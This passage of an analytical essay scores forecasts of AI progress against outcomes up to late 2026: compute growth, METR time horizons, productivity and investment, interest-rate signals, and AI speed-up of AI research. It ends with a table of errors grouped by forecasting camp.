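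The original seven-month doubling time underestimated progress by more than Cotra did. Starting from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days gives about 13 hours by late November 2026, a third of the reported figure. A doubling every 131 days, the rate since 2023 in METR's revised data, gives 40 hours, close to the reported figure. But METR didn't publish that rate until January 2026, when its data already covered part of the period, so the match is only partly a successful prediction.

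Extrapolation predicted the direction and rough shape of the trend correctly, and so did better than most superforecasters in 2022. Its errors came from the choice of how much past data to use. Using all the data since 2019 made the estimates steadier but the forecast less accurate.

### Few economic forecasts are due

A 2023 Goldman Sachs report forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years after widespread adoption. Cunningham also lists a 2.8-point forecast from the same year by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 1 to 1.5% in total over ten years, because companies would find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in that time.

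It is too early to score any of these forecasts. If AI had caused all of the recent 0.7-point rise in American productivity growth, Acemoglu's forecast would already be far too low and the rise would be about half what Goldman Sachs forecast, but nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share.

The Goldman Sachs report also suggested that American investment in AI might approach 1% of GDP by 2030. Furman estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment had already reached about 2.5% of GDP by 2026. Some of that spending would have happened without AI, but the forecast was clearly too low. Revenue also grew faster than even the AI Digest's bullish respondents expected.

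Both economists and AI forecasters underestimated investment in AI and customer spending on it. Economic growth has stayed ordinary, as nearly everyone predicted. Kokotajlo specifically predicted in his 2021 essay that AI would not yet be raising GDP growth in 2026. Furman's estimate of a 0.3% boost to GDP, mostly from building data centres, is small enough to count in Kokotajlo's favour.

Chow and colleagues concluded at the start of 2023 that bond prices were inconsistent with transformative AI within ten years, a forecast that cannot be scored until 2033. The lack of explosive growth in 2026 is consistent with it, but also with almost every other forecast. The simple rule behind the forecast is that interest rates rise when investors expect transformative AI. That rule has failed one test, since Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell after major model releases, but the forecast could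 still be right about the date.

These forecasts are still open:

| Forecast | Made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| World growth of 23% in GATE's default run, which its own developers didn't believe | 2025 | 2027 |
| One-month time horizon (Kwa and colleagues) | 2025 | mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists: 1% from superforecasters, 9% from experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | 2030 |
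| American growth of 2.5% a year; 14% chance of rapid AI progress (Karger and colleagues) | 2025–26 | 2030 |
| No transformative AI within ten years (interest rates) | 2023 | 2033 |
| Total gain in output of about 1 to 1.5% (Acemoglu) | 2024 | 2034 |

The growth forecasts from Karger and colleagues will be hard to interpret, because an ordinary boom could raise growth to 2.5%, from the usual forecast of about 2%, even if AI contributed nothing.

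### The miss on research speed-up

Assessments of how much AI helps with AI research have been the most erratic this year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this help among the areas where the world was behind *AI 2027*, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the outset. In November, Lifland and colleagues put that help five months ahead of the scenario.

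They based this on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times.

Their August model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%, which was a bad miss if the estimate is right. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. At the low end, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2-fold, which would have been a much smaller miss. Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves because parts of METR's assessment are redacted.

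In December 2025, AI Futures Project assumed less help from AI in the early stages than it had before, which now looks like a mistake. If METR's central estimate is right, the earlier, cruder model was more accurate about how much AI would be helping by late 2026.

### Scores by camp

In the table, an error in the indicator means forecasters misjudged how the indicator would change, and an error in the link means they misjudged what would follow from that change.

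| Camp | Prediction | What happened | Direction of error | Where the error lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year (Cotra and Davidson) | About 10.7-fold, possibly more | Too slow | Indicator, mostly algorithms; link to transformation barely tested |
| Capability | Average 9.7% chance of the AI results that occurred (superforecasters, 2022) | They occurred | Too slow | Indicator |
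| Capability | Five benchmark scores for 2025 (AI Digest survey) | Two almost exact, two too low, one too high | Slightly too slow | Small errors in the indicator; benchmark accuracy didn't separate short timelines from long ones |
| Capability | *AI 2027*'s pace in 2025 and early 2026 | 65% of the pace, later 70–90% | Too fast | Indicator; link not yet due |
| Capability | Time horizon doubles every seven months | About three times the predicted length by November 2026 | Too slow | Indicator; link untested |
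| Economic | AI investment near 1% of GDP by 2030 (Goldman Sachs) | About 2.5% by 2026 | Too slow | Indicator; effect on productivity still unclear |
| Economic | Revenue of three AI companies reaches $16 billion (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion | Too slow | Indicator |
| Economic | Good news about AI raises real interest rates | Yields fell after major releases | Wrong sign | Link between expected growth and rates |
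| AI research speed-up | Less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Central estimate of 1.7 at one company | Too slow, if the estimate holds | Probably the link from capability to faster research |
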